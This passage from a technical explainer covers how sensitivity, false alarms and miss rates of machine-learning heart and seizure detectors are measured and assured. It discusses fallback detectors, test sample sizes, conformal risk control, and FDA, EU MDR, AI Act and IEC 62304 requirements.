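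How the device responds to a flag is just as important. Lethal rhythms are rare in most collections of recordings, so they are among the signals most likely to be flagged as unfamiliar. A monitor that ignored flagged windows could silence the alarms that matter most. The device should instead pass those windows to another detector or notify the wearer.

### Switching detectors or running two at once

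A fallback detector helps only if the monitor switches to it at the right moments. Suppose a network detects 950 of 1,000 events and the fallback detects 80% of the events passed to it. The table compares two monitors.

| | Good monitor | Poor monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flags, among the 50 events the network misses | 30 | 5 |
| Flags, among the 950 events the network detects | 20 | 100 |
| Events gained by switching | 24 | 4 |
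| Events lost by switching | 4 | 20 |
| Sensitivity of the device | 97.0% | 93.4% |

With the poor monitor, the device misses more events than the network would miss without a monitor. Engineers therefore have to test the network, monitor and fallback together.

The switch can also cause a delay, as it did in the pacemaker. If an alarm needs three positive four-second windows and the device resets its count when it changes detectors, a switch after the second positive window delays the alarm by eight seconds. A model checker can confirm that the device carries the count over.

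Instead of switching, the device can run both detectors all the time and let either raise the alarm. This cannot reduce the number of events detected. If the first detector misses a share m of all events, and the second also misses a share q of those, the combined sensitivity is

S = 1 − m × q

Suppose the first has a sensitivity of 95% and the second 90%. If their misses are independent, the second overlooks 10% of the events that the first misses, just as it overlooks 10% of all events. The result changes greatly if they tend to miss the same ones:

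| Share of the first detector's misses that the second also misses | Missed events per 1,000 | Combined sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 5 | 99.5% |
| 50% | 25 | 97.5% |
| 100% | 50 | 95.0% |

The second row has five times as many missed events as the first, although each detector performs equally well in both rows. A manufacturer that multiplies the two miss rates together is assuming that the first row applies.

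The two detectors are unlikely to fail independently when they read the same electrode. A loose contact or a filter that removes part of the signal affects both. In ventricular fibrillation, a rule that counts beats and a network that analyses their shape can both fail when the waves are very small. Using different sensors should reduce these shared failures. A seizure detector, for instance, could combine movement with heart rate. Some shared failures would remain, because a mild seizure may cause little change in either.

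The overlap is also hard to measure because it depends on events that the first detector missed. With a sensitivity of 95%, that detector would miss only about 20 events in a test of 400. If the second detector also misses ten of them, the true overlap could plausibly lie between 27% and 73%, which puts the combined sensitivity between 96.4% and 98.6%.

If either detector can trigger the alarm, their false alarms add up. When one raises one false alarm a week and the other raises two, the patient hears up to three. The device could require both detectors to agree, but it would then miss every event that either one misses. If one detector misses 50 events per 1,000, the other misses 100, and half of the 50 are missed by both, the device misses 50 + 100 − 25 = 125 events per 1,000, a sensitivity of 87.5%.

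In a device that gives shocks, a false alarm from either detector could lead to painful treatment. One compromise is to let either detector sound the alarm and start charging the capacitors, but let a conscious patient cancel the shock with a button, as on the Jewel. With most false alarms, the patient then only hears a warning sound, unless the patient is asleep or cannot reach the button in time.

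## Measuring misses on patient recordings

Robustness proofs cover only signals close to recorded ones, so they cannot show how many heart attacks or seizures a detector will miss. To find the miss rate, testers have to run the detector on real events and count the misses. The value of that count depends on how many events there are, how many people they come from, and how the testers select, label and score the recordings.

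### How many events a test needs

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of s and the test contains n independent events. The chance that it detects all of them is sⁿ. If a test produces no misses, testers can be 95% confident that the sensitivity is at least s when sⁿ is 0.05 or less, which means

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(s)

For a sensitivity of 99%, this is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or 298.1, so the test needs 299 events. The last column of the table shows how long it takes to collect them if patients have 2 events per 100 patient-years, the rate in the earlier examples.

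| Sensitivity to be shown | Events needed, with no misses | Patient-years of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 1,450 |
| 95% | 59 | 2,950 |
| 99% | 299 | 14,950 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 149,750 |

Showing 99% sensitivity takes 299 events if the detector misses none, 473 if it misses one, and 628 if it misses two. A good detector can also fail through bad luck. One with a true sensitivity of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of detecting all 299 events.

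With 1,000 patients, collecting 299 events at this rate would take 15 years. Testers therefore record patients in hospital epilepsy units, where doctors often reduce medication to provoke seizures, or test defibrillators on arrhythmias that doctors trigger deliberately. The events in these tests may differ from those that happen at home.

Recordings of heart attacks are the hardest to collect. Even if a detector recognised all 14 balloon occlusions that Angel Medical Systems recorded, its miss rate could be as high as 19%. Outside hospital, testers may be unable to count misses at all, as in the ALERTS trial.

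### Several events from one patient

The formula assumes independent events, but a detector that misses one of a patient's seizures is more likely to miss the next. Statisticians allow for this by reducing the number of events to an effective number:

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of events per patient and ρ is the within-patient correlation. ρ is 0 if the result for one event gives no information about the patient's other events, and 1 if the detector finds either all or none of each patient's events.

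Suppose 100 patients have three events each and ρ is 0.3. The 300 events count as about 188 independent events (300/1.6). If the detector misses none of them, the test excludes only miss rates above about 1.6%, compared with 1.0% for 300 independent events.

Recording more events from the same patient soon adds little information. If the correlation between a patient's events is 0.3, even an unlimited number of them is equivalent to no more than 3.3 independent events. *Seizure Detection Devices* describes the evidence behind an international guideline that recommends wearables for detecting convulsive seizures. Three studies supplied 880 seizures from 68 patients. If each patient had about 13 seizures, the 880 are equivalent to roughly 190 independent seizures at the same correlation.

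The value of 0.3 for ρ is an assumption, and it cannot be improved using a test without misses, because such a test shows no differences between patients. A cautious assessor can count patients instead of events, which is the same as setting ρ to 1.

### What the public databases can show

Many published detectors, including those in *VNN*, rely on two public databases. One of them, CHB-MIT, contains 198 seizures in 982 hours of scalp EEG from 23 people, according to *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024). The patients were children and young adults at Boston Children's Hospital whose seizures had not responded to drugs.

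If detection results for seizures from the same patient have a correlation of 0.3, the 198 seizures provide about as much information as 60 independent ones. Detecting all 198 would then rule out only miss rates above about 5%, at 95% confidence. Counting patients instead of seizures gives a weaker result, because a detector that works for all 23 could still fail completely in up to 12% of patients at the same confidence level. A seizure pattern found in one patient in 20 also has a 31% chance of being absent from a group of 23.

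The MIT-BIH database consists of 48 half-hour ECG recordings made in the 1970s from 47 people. Cardiologists labelled about 110,000 heartbeats, enough for researchers to report accuracy to several decimal places. But because those beats come from only 47 people, a detector that works for all of them could still fail in up to 6% of patients. The database also contains almost no ventricular fibrillation, the deadliest rhythm, so a high score is no evidence that a device can detect it.

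ANSI/AAMI EC57, an American standard for testing ECG algorithms, and IEC 60601-2-47, the international standard for ambulatory ECG systems, both use MIT-BIH and other databases, including one from Creighton University with 35 recordings of dangerous ventricular rhythms. The standards describe how to match an algorithm's output to the expert labels and which figures to report. This makes results comparable, but compliance does not show that an algorithm is sensitive enough. An algorithm with a perfect score on the 35 Creighton recordings could still have a true miss rate of 8%. Developers have also had access to these recordings for decades, so they may have tuned their algorithms to them.

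### Choices that inflate the result

Researchers can overestimate sensitivity by training and testing on the same patients. If they shuffle all windows before splitting them into training and test sets, neighbouring windows from one seizure can end up in both, and the network is tested on signals very similar to those it was trained on. Dan and colleagues therefore recommend that no patient appear in both sets. For a detector trained on one person, the training recordings must be older than the test recordings. An earlier review, *Ictal autonomic changes as a tool for seizure detection*, found that 10 of 21 studies had trained and tested on the same dataset.

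Scoring windows instead of events can hide misses. Suppose a patient has one five-minute seizure and five 20-second seizures. With four-second windows, the long seizure fills 75 windows and the short ones fill 25 in total. A detector that finds only the long seizure detects 75% of the windows but only one of the six seizures (17%).

Event scoring can be too generous as well. Under the SzCORE rules, any overlap counts as a detection, and the alarm may come up to 30 seconds before the seizure or 60 seconds after it. These rules suit a doctor who reviews recordings later. Some of these detections would be too late for an alarm that should bring help during a convulsion, so testers also need to report the delay.

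Labels made with the device's help are harder to correct for. In *Real world performance of an FDA cleared seizure detector*, 35 patients wore a wristband at home. Carers confirmed or rejected each alert and could add seizures that the wristband had missed. Reviewers then examined the recorded signals only for these alerts and reported seizures, so they would have missed any seizure that neither the wristband nor a person noticed.

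Relying on patients to report the seizures a device misses can considerably overstate its sensitivity. *Automated seizure detection using wearable devices* (Mohamed, Shaikh and Piaggio, 2026) cites a study in which patients failed to report 86% of the seizures they had during sleep. Suppose a wristband detects 80 of 100 night-time seizures and patients report only three of the 20 it misses. Its sensitivity would appear to be 80 out of 83, or 96%, when it is actually 80%.

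### An independent test of 28 seizure algorithms

A competition in 2025 avoided most of these problems. *Quantifying the Generalization Gap in Seizure Detection* (Dan, Shahbazinia and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 algorithms on 4,360 hours of EEG that their developers had never seen, recorded from 65 patients at a Danish epilepsy centre. Three specialists had marked 398 seizures and settled their disagreements by discussion.

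The organisers ranked the algorithms by F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value (PPV) and is high only if both are. The table shows the winner and three others.

| Algorithm | Sensitivity | PPV | False alarms a day | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sz Transformer (winner) | 37% | 29% | 1 | 32% |
| DeepSOZ-HEM | 58% | 21% | 14 | 30% |
| HySEIZa v2 | 72% | 8% | 29 | 14% |
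| STORM | 99% | 1% | 290 | 2% |

STORM's 99% sensitivity means little because the system raised a false alarm about every five minutes. Under the scoring rules, a one-minute seizure counts as detected if an alarm falls within a 150-second window around it. Alarms raised at random at that rate would "detect" about 40% of such seizures.

Nearly all the developers had reported much better results on data they chose themselves. The algorithms called Random Forest and ConvNet, both trained only on CHB-MIT, had self-reported F1 scores of 80% and 80–90%, but scored 5% and 3% in the competition. Different scoring methods may explain part of the gap, but the selection of recordings also seems to matter. The algorithm eventNet scored 53% on a public database of selected files and 14% on the continuous Danish recordings.

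None of the five best algorithms detected any seizures in 15 of the 65 patients (23%). This is the most extreme form of within-patient correlation, and more recordings from the other 50 patients would not have revealed it. Short seizures were also harder to detect. The seizures that few algorithms found had a median length of 48 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for those that most algorithms found.

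Seizure detectors may perform better in other tests. The recordings used here included subtle seizures, which are much harder to detect than convulsions, and the ranking rewarded a balance between misses and false alarms. Dan and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of commercial programs on different data, in which sensitivity was 68% to 81%, with more false alarms.

### Trials of seizure wearables

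*Standards for testing and clinical validation of seizure detection devices* (Beniczky and Ryvlin, 2018) divides studies into five phases, 0 to 4. According to *The Challenging Path to Developing a Mobile Health Device for Epilepsy*, phase 0 studies can use existing recordings, and phase 4 studies follow a large group of patients in everyday life at several sites.

Phase 3 tests a finished device in real time, with an algorithm fixed in advance, against video and EEG. It requires at least 30 seizures from at least 20 patients. These minimums are low for a safety claim because a device that detected all 30 seizures could still miss 9.5% of seizures in general, even if the 30 were independent.

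*Seizure detection using wearable electrocardiogram connected to a smartphone* (Jeppesen, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) reports a phase 3 study of a chest patch that detects seizures from changes in heart rhythm. The patch uses a calculated index with a threshold set from each patient's first 24 hours. It detected 38 of 42 seizures, a sensitivity of 90.5% (95% confidence interval 77.4% to 97.3%), and raised an average of 2.5 false alarms a day.

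Those 42 seizures came from 17 patients. The researchers excluded another 19 patients from the calculation because their heart rate had not risen by more than 50 beats a minute during their first seizure. The result therefore applies to roughly half of patients, and a new user has to have a seizure before anyone knows whether the device is suitable.

The median sensitivity per patient was 100%, although the device missed four seizures. A median can be 100% even if the device works badly for a minority of patients, so it is a poor measure of safety. The device also detected every seizure that developed into a full convulsion, but the percentages imply that there were only 19 of these. Even with no misses in 19 seizures, the true miss rate could be 15%.

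EpiWatch, a smartwatch app for convulsive seizures, has stronger results, which the American Academy of Neurology (2026) announced in May. The trial monitored 242 patients in hospital for about two and a half days each. The app detected 46 of the 47 convulsive seizures, which occurred in 37 patients. If the seizures were independent, the true miss rate could still be as high as 9.7%.

The one miss happened while a carer was holding down the patient's arm. A carer may well do this during a real seizure, but then someone is already there to help. *High Accuracy for Detecting Tonic Clonic Seizures (TCSs) Using an Apple Watch* (Krauss, Shah and colleagues, 2024), an earlier presentation of the same trial, adds that 20 of the 56 false alarms were seizures of other kinds. The app raised about one false alarm every 12 days. EpiWatch's developer paid for the trial, but an independent panel classified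 the seizures without seeing the app's detections.

Mohamed and colleagues pooled 31 studies of wearables that do not rely on EEG. Sensitivity for convulsive seizures was 89.9% (95% confidence interval 85.0% to 93.9%), with 1.43 false alarms a day. For focal seizures, which start in one part of the brain and may involve little movement, sensitivity across nine studies was 73.5% (57.4% to 87.0%), with 2.85 false alarms a day. Individual results for convulsive seizures ranged from 48% to 100%, so the average is a poor estimate for any particular device. The American Epilepsy Society (2026) also notes that performance varies with the device, study design and setting.

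### Alerts from implanted heart monitors

The largest recent comparison of implanted heart monitors, *Accuracy of implantable loop recorders* (Kamsani, Middeldorp and colleagues, *JACC: Clinical Electrophysiology*, 2026), concerns false alerts. It covers a random sample of 1,140 patients with monitors from four manufacturers, and physicians checked all 25,826 alerts. The alerts date from January 2022 to March 2023, so newer models have since replaced some of the monitors.

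| Monitor | PPV in the main comparison | PPV for fast rhythms |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Scientific LUX-Dx | 73% | 61% |
| Medtronic LINQ II | 56% | 29% |
| Abbott Confirm Rx | 51% | 27% |
| Biotronik Biomonitor III | 23% | 62% |

The study included only recordings that had triggered an alert, so it cannot show which monitor misses the fewest events. A manufacturer can raise the PPV by making a monitor less sensitive, which would look like an improvement in this table. The monitors also went to different patients, and PPV is higher in patients who have more arrhythmias.

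Only 1% of the Confirm Rx's pause alerts were correct. The physicians attributed about 80% of the false alerts to undersensing, in which the device fails to register heartbeats and reports the gap as a pause. Undersensing can also cause an implant to miss a fast rhythm, so this result gives a hint about misses.

Implicity advertises that its cloud software reduces false alerts "by up to 76%". *Performance of a cloud-based AI solution for reducing false positive alerts* (Varma, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026), one of the two studies it cites, covers 2,659 episodes from 1,710 patients. The software removed 75.6% of false episodes from monitors without the manufacturer's own AI filter and 61.6% from monitors with one. The lower figure applies to clinics that add Implicity's software to an existing AI filter.

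The software also removed 1.7% of the true episodes from monitors with an AI filter and 5.7% from those without. Cardiac Rhythm News' *Analyses reveal why false positives persist in AI-equipped implantable cardiac monitors* (2026) gives the shares of false and unclear episodes in the same data. Combining the two sets of percentages gives an estimate of the underlying counts.

| Estimated episodes | With manufacturer's AI | Without |
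|---|---|---|
| True | 180 | 750 |
| True, but removed by the software | 3 | 43 |
| False, and removed by the software | 100 | 740 |

The software therefore removed about 46 of some 930 true episodes, or one for every 18 false episodes it removed. Whether that is acceptable depends on which rhythms were lost. Missing a brief episode of atrial fibrillation may make no difference to treatment, but a missed ventricular tachycardia could have been the only warning. Overall sensitivity counts both misses equally, so a manufacturer should report sensitivity separately for each rhythm.

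This sensitivity excludes all events that the implants never recorded and the 22% of episodes that the reviewers could not classify with confidence. The researchers also chose the sample to include every type of episode from each device, so the mix differs from what a clinic would see.

To count an implant's misses, testers need a second device that records continuously at the same time. Patients can wear an ECG recorder for days or weeks, which is long enough to catch frequent episodes of atrial fibrillation but rarely long enough to catch a lethal rhythm.

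### Setting the threshold with conformal risk control

Developers can fix the alarm threshold and then measure sensitivity, or they can use recorded events to choose a threshold that keeps the average miss rate below a target. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple procedure for the second approach, with a mathematical guarantee that requires no assumptions about how the network works or what distribution the signals follow.

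The manufacturer runs the trained detector on n recorded events that played no part in its training. For each possible threshold, it counts the number k of events the detector would miss. It then chooses the highest threshold for which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target miss rate. With 299 events and a target of 1%, k can be at most 2, so the manufacturer sets the threshold at the third-lowest score among the 299 events.

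The guarantee assumes that the next event comes from the same source as the 299. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 300 places in the ranking. The detector misses the event only if its score is one of the three lowest, and the chance of that is 3/300, or 1%.

This method allows two misses in 299 events, while the earlier formula allowed none, because its guarantee is weaker. The 1% is an average over all the sets of 299 events that a manufacturer might have collected. Some sets contain few difficult events and lead to a threshold that is too high. A manufacturer using this method has a 42% chance of getting a detector that misses more than 1% of events, and at 95% confidence the miss rate could be up to 2.1%. A regulator who wants assurance about one device still needs the larger test.

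Angelopoulos and colleagues checked the average miss rate on images of growths in the gut, counting any part of a growth that the program overlooked as a miss. With a target of 10%, the miss rate averaged 9.87% over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points.

The procedure limits misses but not false alarms. With fewer than 99 events, no threshold meets a 1% target, even if the detector misses none of them. The procedure then defaults to its most cautious setting, which makes the detector alarm constantly. The manufacturer has to measure the false alarm rate separately and improve the detector if the rate is too high.

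Lowering the threshold preserves earlier robustness proofs for event windows, because a score that stays above the old threshold also stays above the new one. But it can invalidate proofs that the detector raises no false alarms.

The guarantee also requires that lowering the threshold never cause additional misses. This is true of a network's score alone, but in a whole device with a transmission limit, like the Zio AT, a lower threshold can cause misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the miss rate can be almost anything, whatever the target. A manufacturer therefore has to remove such limits before the test or include them in it.

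Three seizures from one patient are not equivalent to three seizures from different patients, so the manufacturer can treat each patient as one unit and measure the share of that patient's events that the detector misses. The guarantee then applies to the average share missed for a new patient. With the 23 people in CHB-MIT, the lowest possible target for that average would be 1/24, or 4.2%.

### When future patients differ

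All this depends on future events resembling the recorded ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024), which applies the method to lung scans, explains that the calibration data must be representative of the new scan. *ReCIRC* (2026) adds that the data used to train the model must be independent of both the calibration data and the new case.

Suppose a manufacturer sets a detector's threshold for a 1% miss rate using recordings from adults in hospital. If 5% of events in real use have a pattern absent from those recordings, and the detector misses all of them, the overall miss rate rises to about 6%, an increase the manufacturer could not predict from the calibration data.

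*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) includes a general limit on such errors. For a fixed threshold, a change of population can raise the miss rate by at most the total variation distance between the old and new events. This distance is the largest difference between the two populations in the probability of any set of signals. In the example it is 0.05, so the miss rate can rise by up to five percentage points. The limit is of little practical use without an estimate of this distance, which requires recordings from the new population.

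A manufacturer can correct for a known difference between the recordings and real use. If children account for 10% of the recorded events but 40% of those in use, it can multiply the weight of each child's event by four and each adult's by two thirds. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds if the weights are correct. But no weighting can make up for a type of event that is missing from the recordings.

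Chatterjee, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Making Conformal Predictors Robust in Healthcare Settings*, tested related methods on EEGs. Their program gives a set of possible labels instead of an alarm, and the set should contain the correct label in a stated share of cases. For new patients, all four methods fell well short of that share in a task with six kinds of EEG event, and somewhat short in separating normal from abnormal EEGs. One method, which calibrates each case on similar recordings, produced smaller sets for new patients. The researchers take this as a sign that the method was overconfident.

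Differences between patients may not explain the whole shortfall. When the researchers mixed all the samples at random, the standard method's sets contained the correct label in only 53% of cases, against a target of 80%. Random mixing should make the calibration and test samples equivalent, which in theory guarantees about 80% on average. Such a low result suggests a fault in the program or in how the researchers divided the data, and the same fault could have affected the test on new patients.

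## Assembling the evidence for a regulator

Before selling a device, a manufacturer has to assemble its risk analysis, test results and any proofs for a regulator. The FDA, EU law and IEC 62304, the main standard for medical software, all rely on a documented development process, risk management and testing. None of them requires a formal proof about a trained network, but a manufacturer can submit one as additional evidence.

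### IEC 62304 and the trained network

IEC 62304 sets out how manufacturers develop and maintain medical software. It classifies software by the worst harm a failure could cause, after accounting for protective measures outside the software. Class A software cannot create an unacceptable risk, class B software could cause a minor injury, and class C software could cause a serious injury or death. An ICD's detection software belongs in class C.

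The class determines how much work the later steps require. Engineers plan the project, write requirements, design the software, and build and check each unit of code. They then combine the units, test the whole system, and list every known defect that remains at release, with a reason for leaving it. After release, they assess the risk of each change and retest the software around it. The manufacturer chooses its own criteria for checking a unit, so it may use proofs or rely on tests.

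This process suits hand-written alarm logic but fits a trained network badly:

- **Requirements.** Engineers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. No particular weight in a network fulfils the requirement "detect a seizure".
- **Test coverage.** Engineers often measure how much of the code their tests run. A typical network puts every window through the same multiplications, so a single window can run all of its code and give 100% coverage.
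- **Data.** A network's behaviour depends on its training recordings and their labels. The standard dates from 2006, with an amendment in 2015, and has no rules for choosing patients or settling disagreements between experts.
- **Defects.** A programmer can find and correct the faulty line in a hand-written rule. A missed seizure has no such line, and retraining the network to catch it may cause a different miss.
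- **Changes.** Retraining can alter every weight, so no part of the network stays untouched.

IEC 62304 also does not cover validation. A manufacturer could follow every step and still produce a detector that misses half of all events.

### What FDA asks for

FDA has three main routes to market. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices, such as the Guardian and the Jewel, and requires evidence that the device is safe and effective. A 510(k) clearance, the route the Zio AT took, requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A De Novo request is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk.

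FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) has the most detailed recommendations for devices with machine learning and covers all three routes. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency listed finishing it among its top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. Even the final version will not be binding, and manufacturers may use other methods that satisfy the law.

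FDA recommends testing performance on data that was not used in development and that generally comes from different sites. It suggests at least three US clinical sites in different regions, and considers a single site useful only as a starting point. By that standard, a good result on CHB-MIT, which comes from one hospital in Boston, would be preliminary evidence. Manufacturers should also explain how experts produced the labels and how much those experts disagreed. For seizures, this matters as much as sensitivity, because the choice of experts can change the number of events severalfold.

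The agency wants results for subgroups because a good average can hide poor performance in some patients. The subgroups should generally include sex, age, race, ethnicity, type of disease, clinical site and recording equipment. But the test need not include enough patients from a subgroup for a statistically firm result unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about that subgroup. If a detector finds all 20 events recorded in older women, for example, its true miss rate in that group could still be 14%.

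Several other recommendations bear on problems described earlier:

- The manufacturer should report any difference between the model it tested and the one it releases, and assess the effect on safety. This would apply to a company that tests a 32-bit network and installs an 8-bit version.
- It should explain how it chose the alarm threshold.
- It should check that users receive and understand the device's information. For a seizure alarm, this means testing whether a sleeping carer wakes up.

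FDA's recommendations on data, validation, monitoring and cybersecurity do not include a mathematical proof. The closest to a robustness proof is the recommendation that manufacturers assess how the model performs under reasonably foreseeable changes in its input and conditions of use. FDA does not specify a method, so a manufacturer could add noise to recordings and count the errors. For protection against attacks, the minimum is to test the software with malformed input and try to break into it.

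### Monitoring after sale

The FDA acknowledges that testing before sale may not control every risk, because patients, equipment and disease patterns change. It also warns that users may not notice when a highly automated device's performance declines. A good monitoring plan would therefore track changes in the input signals, the patients and the model's performance, and state how the manufacturer will respond.

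FDA can require such a plan as a condition of premarket approval, or for a new type of device that comes through De Novo, but it generally does not require one for a 510(k). The Zio AT reached the market through a 510(k), and its failures to notify doctors emerged once patients were using it. All manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but they can't report a missed event until someone notices it.

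A plan could include a regular search for events the device missed. For example, the manufacturer could ask a random sample of patients to wear a second recorder for two weeks each year and have experts review the full recordings, though this would rarely catch a lethal rhythm.

### Updates that FDA approves in advance

A manufacturer normally needs FDA's permission for any change to a device that could significantly affect its safety. Since 2022, US law has allowed the agency to authorise certain future changes along with the device, in a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. FDA issued its current final guidance on these plans for AI in August 2025.

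A plan has three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The changes have to be specific enough to test and should keep the device within its intended use. For example, the maker of a seizure detector might plan to retrain its network each year on new recordings, but could not use that plan to make the device detect heart attacks.

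For a detector that patients depend on, the protocol could require that the new version:

1. meets the original sensitivity target on recordings that the developers have never used;
2. detects every stored event that the old version detects, or has a specialist's written justification for each exception;
3. passes the same robustness and implication proofs as the first approved version.

The first two are tests, and FDA's guidance concentrates on testing. The third would be the manufacturer's own addition.

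Repeated updates make mistakes more likely. If a test passes an inadequate version 5% of the time, a manufacturer that tries ten inadequate versions has a 40% chance that at least one passes, assuming the results are independent. Reusing test recordings also lets developers gradually learn which changes improve the score. The protocol should therefore limit the number of attempts and supply new recordings for later updates.

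### Wellness devices

FDA does not review every wearable that monitors the heart. Its guidance on general wellness products, revised in January 2026, covers low-risk devices for purposes such as fitness, sleep and stress. A non-invasive wristband may estimate heart rate variability, blood oxygen or blood pressure without review if the maker offers the values only for wellness. The wristband may suggest that a user see a health professional when a reading is unusual, but it may not name a disease or give continuing alerts that guide medical care.

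The boundary depends on what the maker says the device is for. A wristband that shows the wearer's pulse overnight can be a wellness product. If the maker says it warns carers of seizures, it is a medical device, even with the same sensors and software. Implants are always outside the wellness policy.

A patient who uses a wellness product as a medical alarm may take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong, even though the maker has not had to measure how many events the product misses.

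### The position in the EU in December 2026

In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation puts ICDs and other powered implants in its highest risk class. Vital-sign monitors are one class lower if a change in those signs could mean immediate danger. For both classes, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has designated to assess products. The regulation requires clinical evidence, and it requires software to be developed in line with the state of the art, including verification and validation, but the manufacturer chooses the methods.

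The AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which includes AI that is a medical device needing assessment by a notified body, or a safety component of such a device. The system must be appropriately accurate and robust, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. The manufacturer must test it against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. A maximum miss rate is one such threshold, and only testing on recordings can show that the system meets it. The Act also requires protection against adversarial examples where appropriate, but does not require a proof of robustness.

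These duties will not apply to AI in medical devices and other regulated products until 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. A system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, so manufacturers will need to know whether retraining counts as such a change.

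The same regulation allows the European Commission to limit AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must publish guidelines on avoiding duplicate work by August 2027. Notified bodies will need to be designated for particular kinds of AI, and heart and seizure detectors fall in the category of systems that process "signal and audio data".

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a larger reform that would simplify device rules to reduce the burden on manufacturers, according to the European Parliament's summary (2025). The proposal would also move device law from Section A to Section B of an annex to the AI Act. *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) examines this change. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, but reach those in Section B mainly through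 each product's own legislation. The July 2026 regulation moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on the reform by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove overlapping AI requirements, have the Commission write rules for AI devices in later legal acts, and let manufacturers make certain updates without repeating the full assessment. The whole Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, before negotiations with the member states' governments.

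MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) gives the manufacturers' view that AI requirements should apply to them only through device law. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objects that patients' protection would then depend on future rules with no guaranteed date or content. CPME (2026), which represents European doctors, also wants the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness to keep applying to devices. After the committee's vote, the TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks. It represents testing organisations, which have a commercial interest in such checks.

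The timing gives the critics' argument some support. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a single set of rules will work only if the later legal acts and standards are ready before August 2028. Until then, manufacturers must follow the Medical Device Regulation and prepare for AI Act duties that may change.

### Standards that mention formal methods

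The voluntary ISO/IEC 24029 standards cover the robustness of neural networks, including formal proofs of it. Part 1, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to state a robustness property and how to choose and apply a formal method to check it. Part 2 does not set a perturbation bound δ for ECGs or EEGs, or the share of windows for which a detector must be provably robust.

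*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, reports that this series recommends formal methods for high-risk systems, as do ISO/PAS 8800, for road vehicles, and ISO/IEC 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. None of these is specific to medical devices, and a recommendation in a voluntary standard creates no legal duty.

Fink and colleagues also describe the workflow that these documents recommend. Safety engineers derive a general requirement from a risk analysis, a specialist in the system turns it into exact limits, and an expert in formal methods encodes those limits for a tool. For a heart monitor, the requirement might be that the patient's breathing must not cause the monitor to miss a heart attack. A signal engineer would then specify the size and frequency of baseline drift that the monitor must tolerate, and the formal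 methods expert would write this as a formula. The team may have to repeat these steps several times, because a formula that a tool can check may no longer express what the cardiologist meant.

If the European Commission formally recognises a standard under the EU's AI Act, authorities presume that a manufacturer who follows it complies with the matching requirements. A standard that included proofs could therefore make them routine without a change in the law.

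### A proposal to add proofs to each stage

*The Future of Safety for SaMD* (September 2026) proposes adding formal methods to every stage of IEC 62304. It covers ordinary software for artificial organs, not trained networks. Engineers from Runtime Verification and Assurea wrote it with several co-authors. Both companies sell verification services and would gain if manufacturers adopted the proposal.

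The table gives the main additions and how far each would help with a learned detector, judging by the results in earlier sections.

| Stage | Proposed addition | Use for a learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Exact properties and a list of assumptions | Useful, but nobody can define the event itself |
| Units | Proof that each unit of code is correct for all permitted inputs | Works for filters and alarm code, but rarely for a whole network |
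| Integration | Model checking of how the units interact | Works if the model allows every possible network output |
| System | Proofs that include a model of the patient | Works for pacemaker timing, but no adequate model of seizures exists |
| Release | An assurance case that names every unproved property | Works |
| Changes | Repeating only the proofs that a change affects | Retraining affects most proofs about the network |
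| Use | Monitors for assumptions that nobody could prove | Can detect a bad signal, but not most missed events |

The proposal's strongest evidence comes from other industries. Engineers proved the software logic for the driverless trains on Line 14 of the Paris Métro, and the software's developers report no faults since the line opened in 1998. The nuclear regulator accepted proofs as well as tests for the reactor shutdown software at Ontario's Darlington power station. Before NASA launched the Deep Space 1 probe, formal analysis found five timing faults that the probe's developers said testing would have missed.

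Companies selling the method selected these success stories, which do not show how often proofs cost more than they were worth. The software in them also had exact specifications. Engineers can express the requirement that trains must not collide in terms of position and speed, but no comparable definition exists for a seizure.

The proposal at one point describes formal verification as "leaving nothing to chance", but later names three gaps: properties that nobody wrote down, untested assumptions about the hardware and surroundings, and differences between a model and the real software. It argues that naming these gaps is an advantage, because a team that only runs tests may not know what it has left unexamined.

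### An assurance case for an imaginary seizure monitor

An assurance case is a structured argument linking the claim that a device is safe to the evidence for it. The FDA has recommended such cases for infusion pumps since 2014. If the case lists its assumptions and gaps alongside the evidence, an assessor can see which parts of the argument rest on proof, which on testing and which on judgement.

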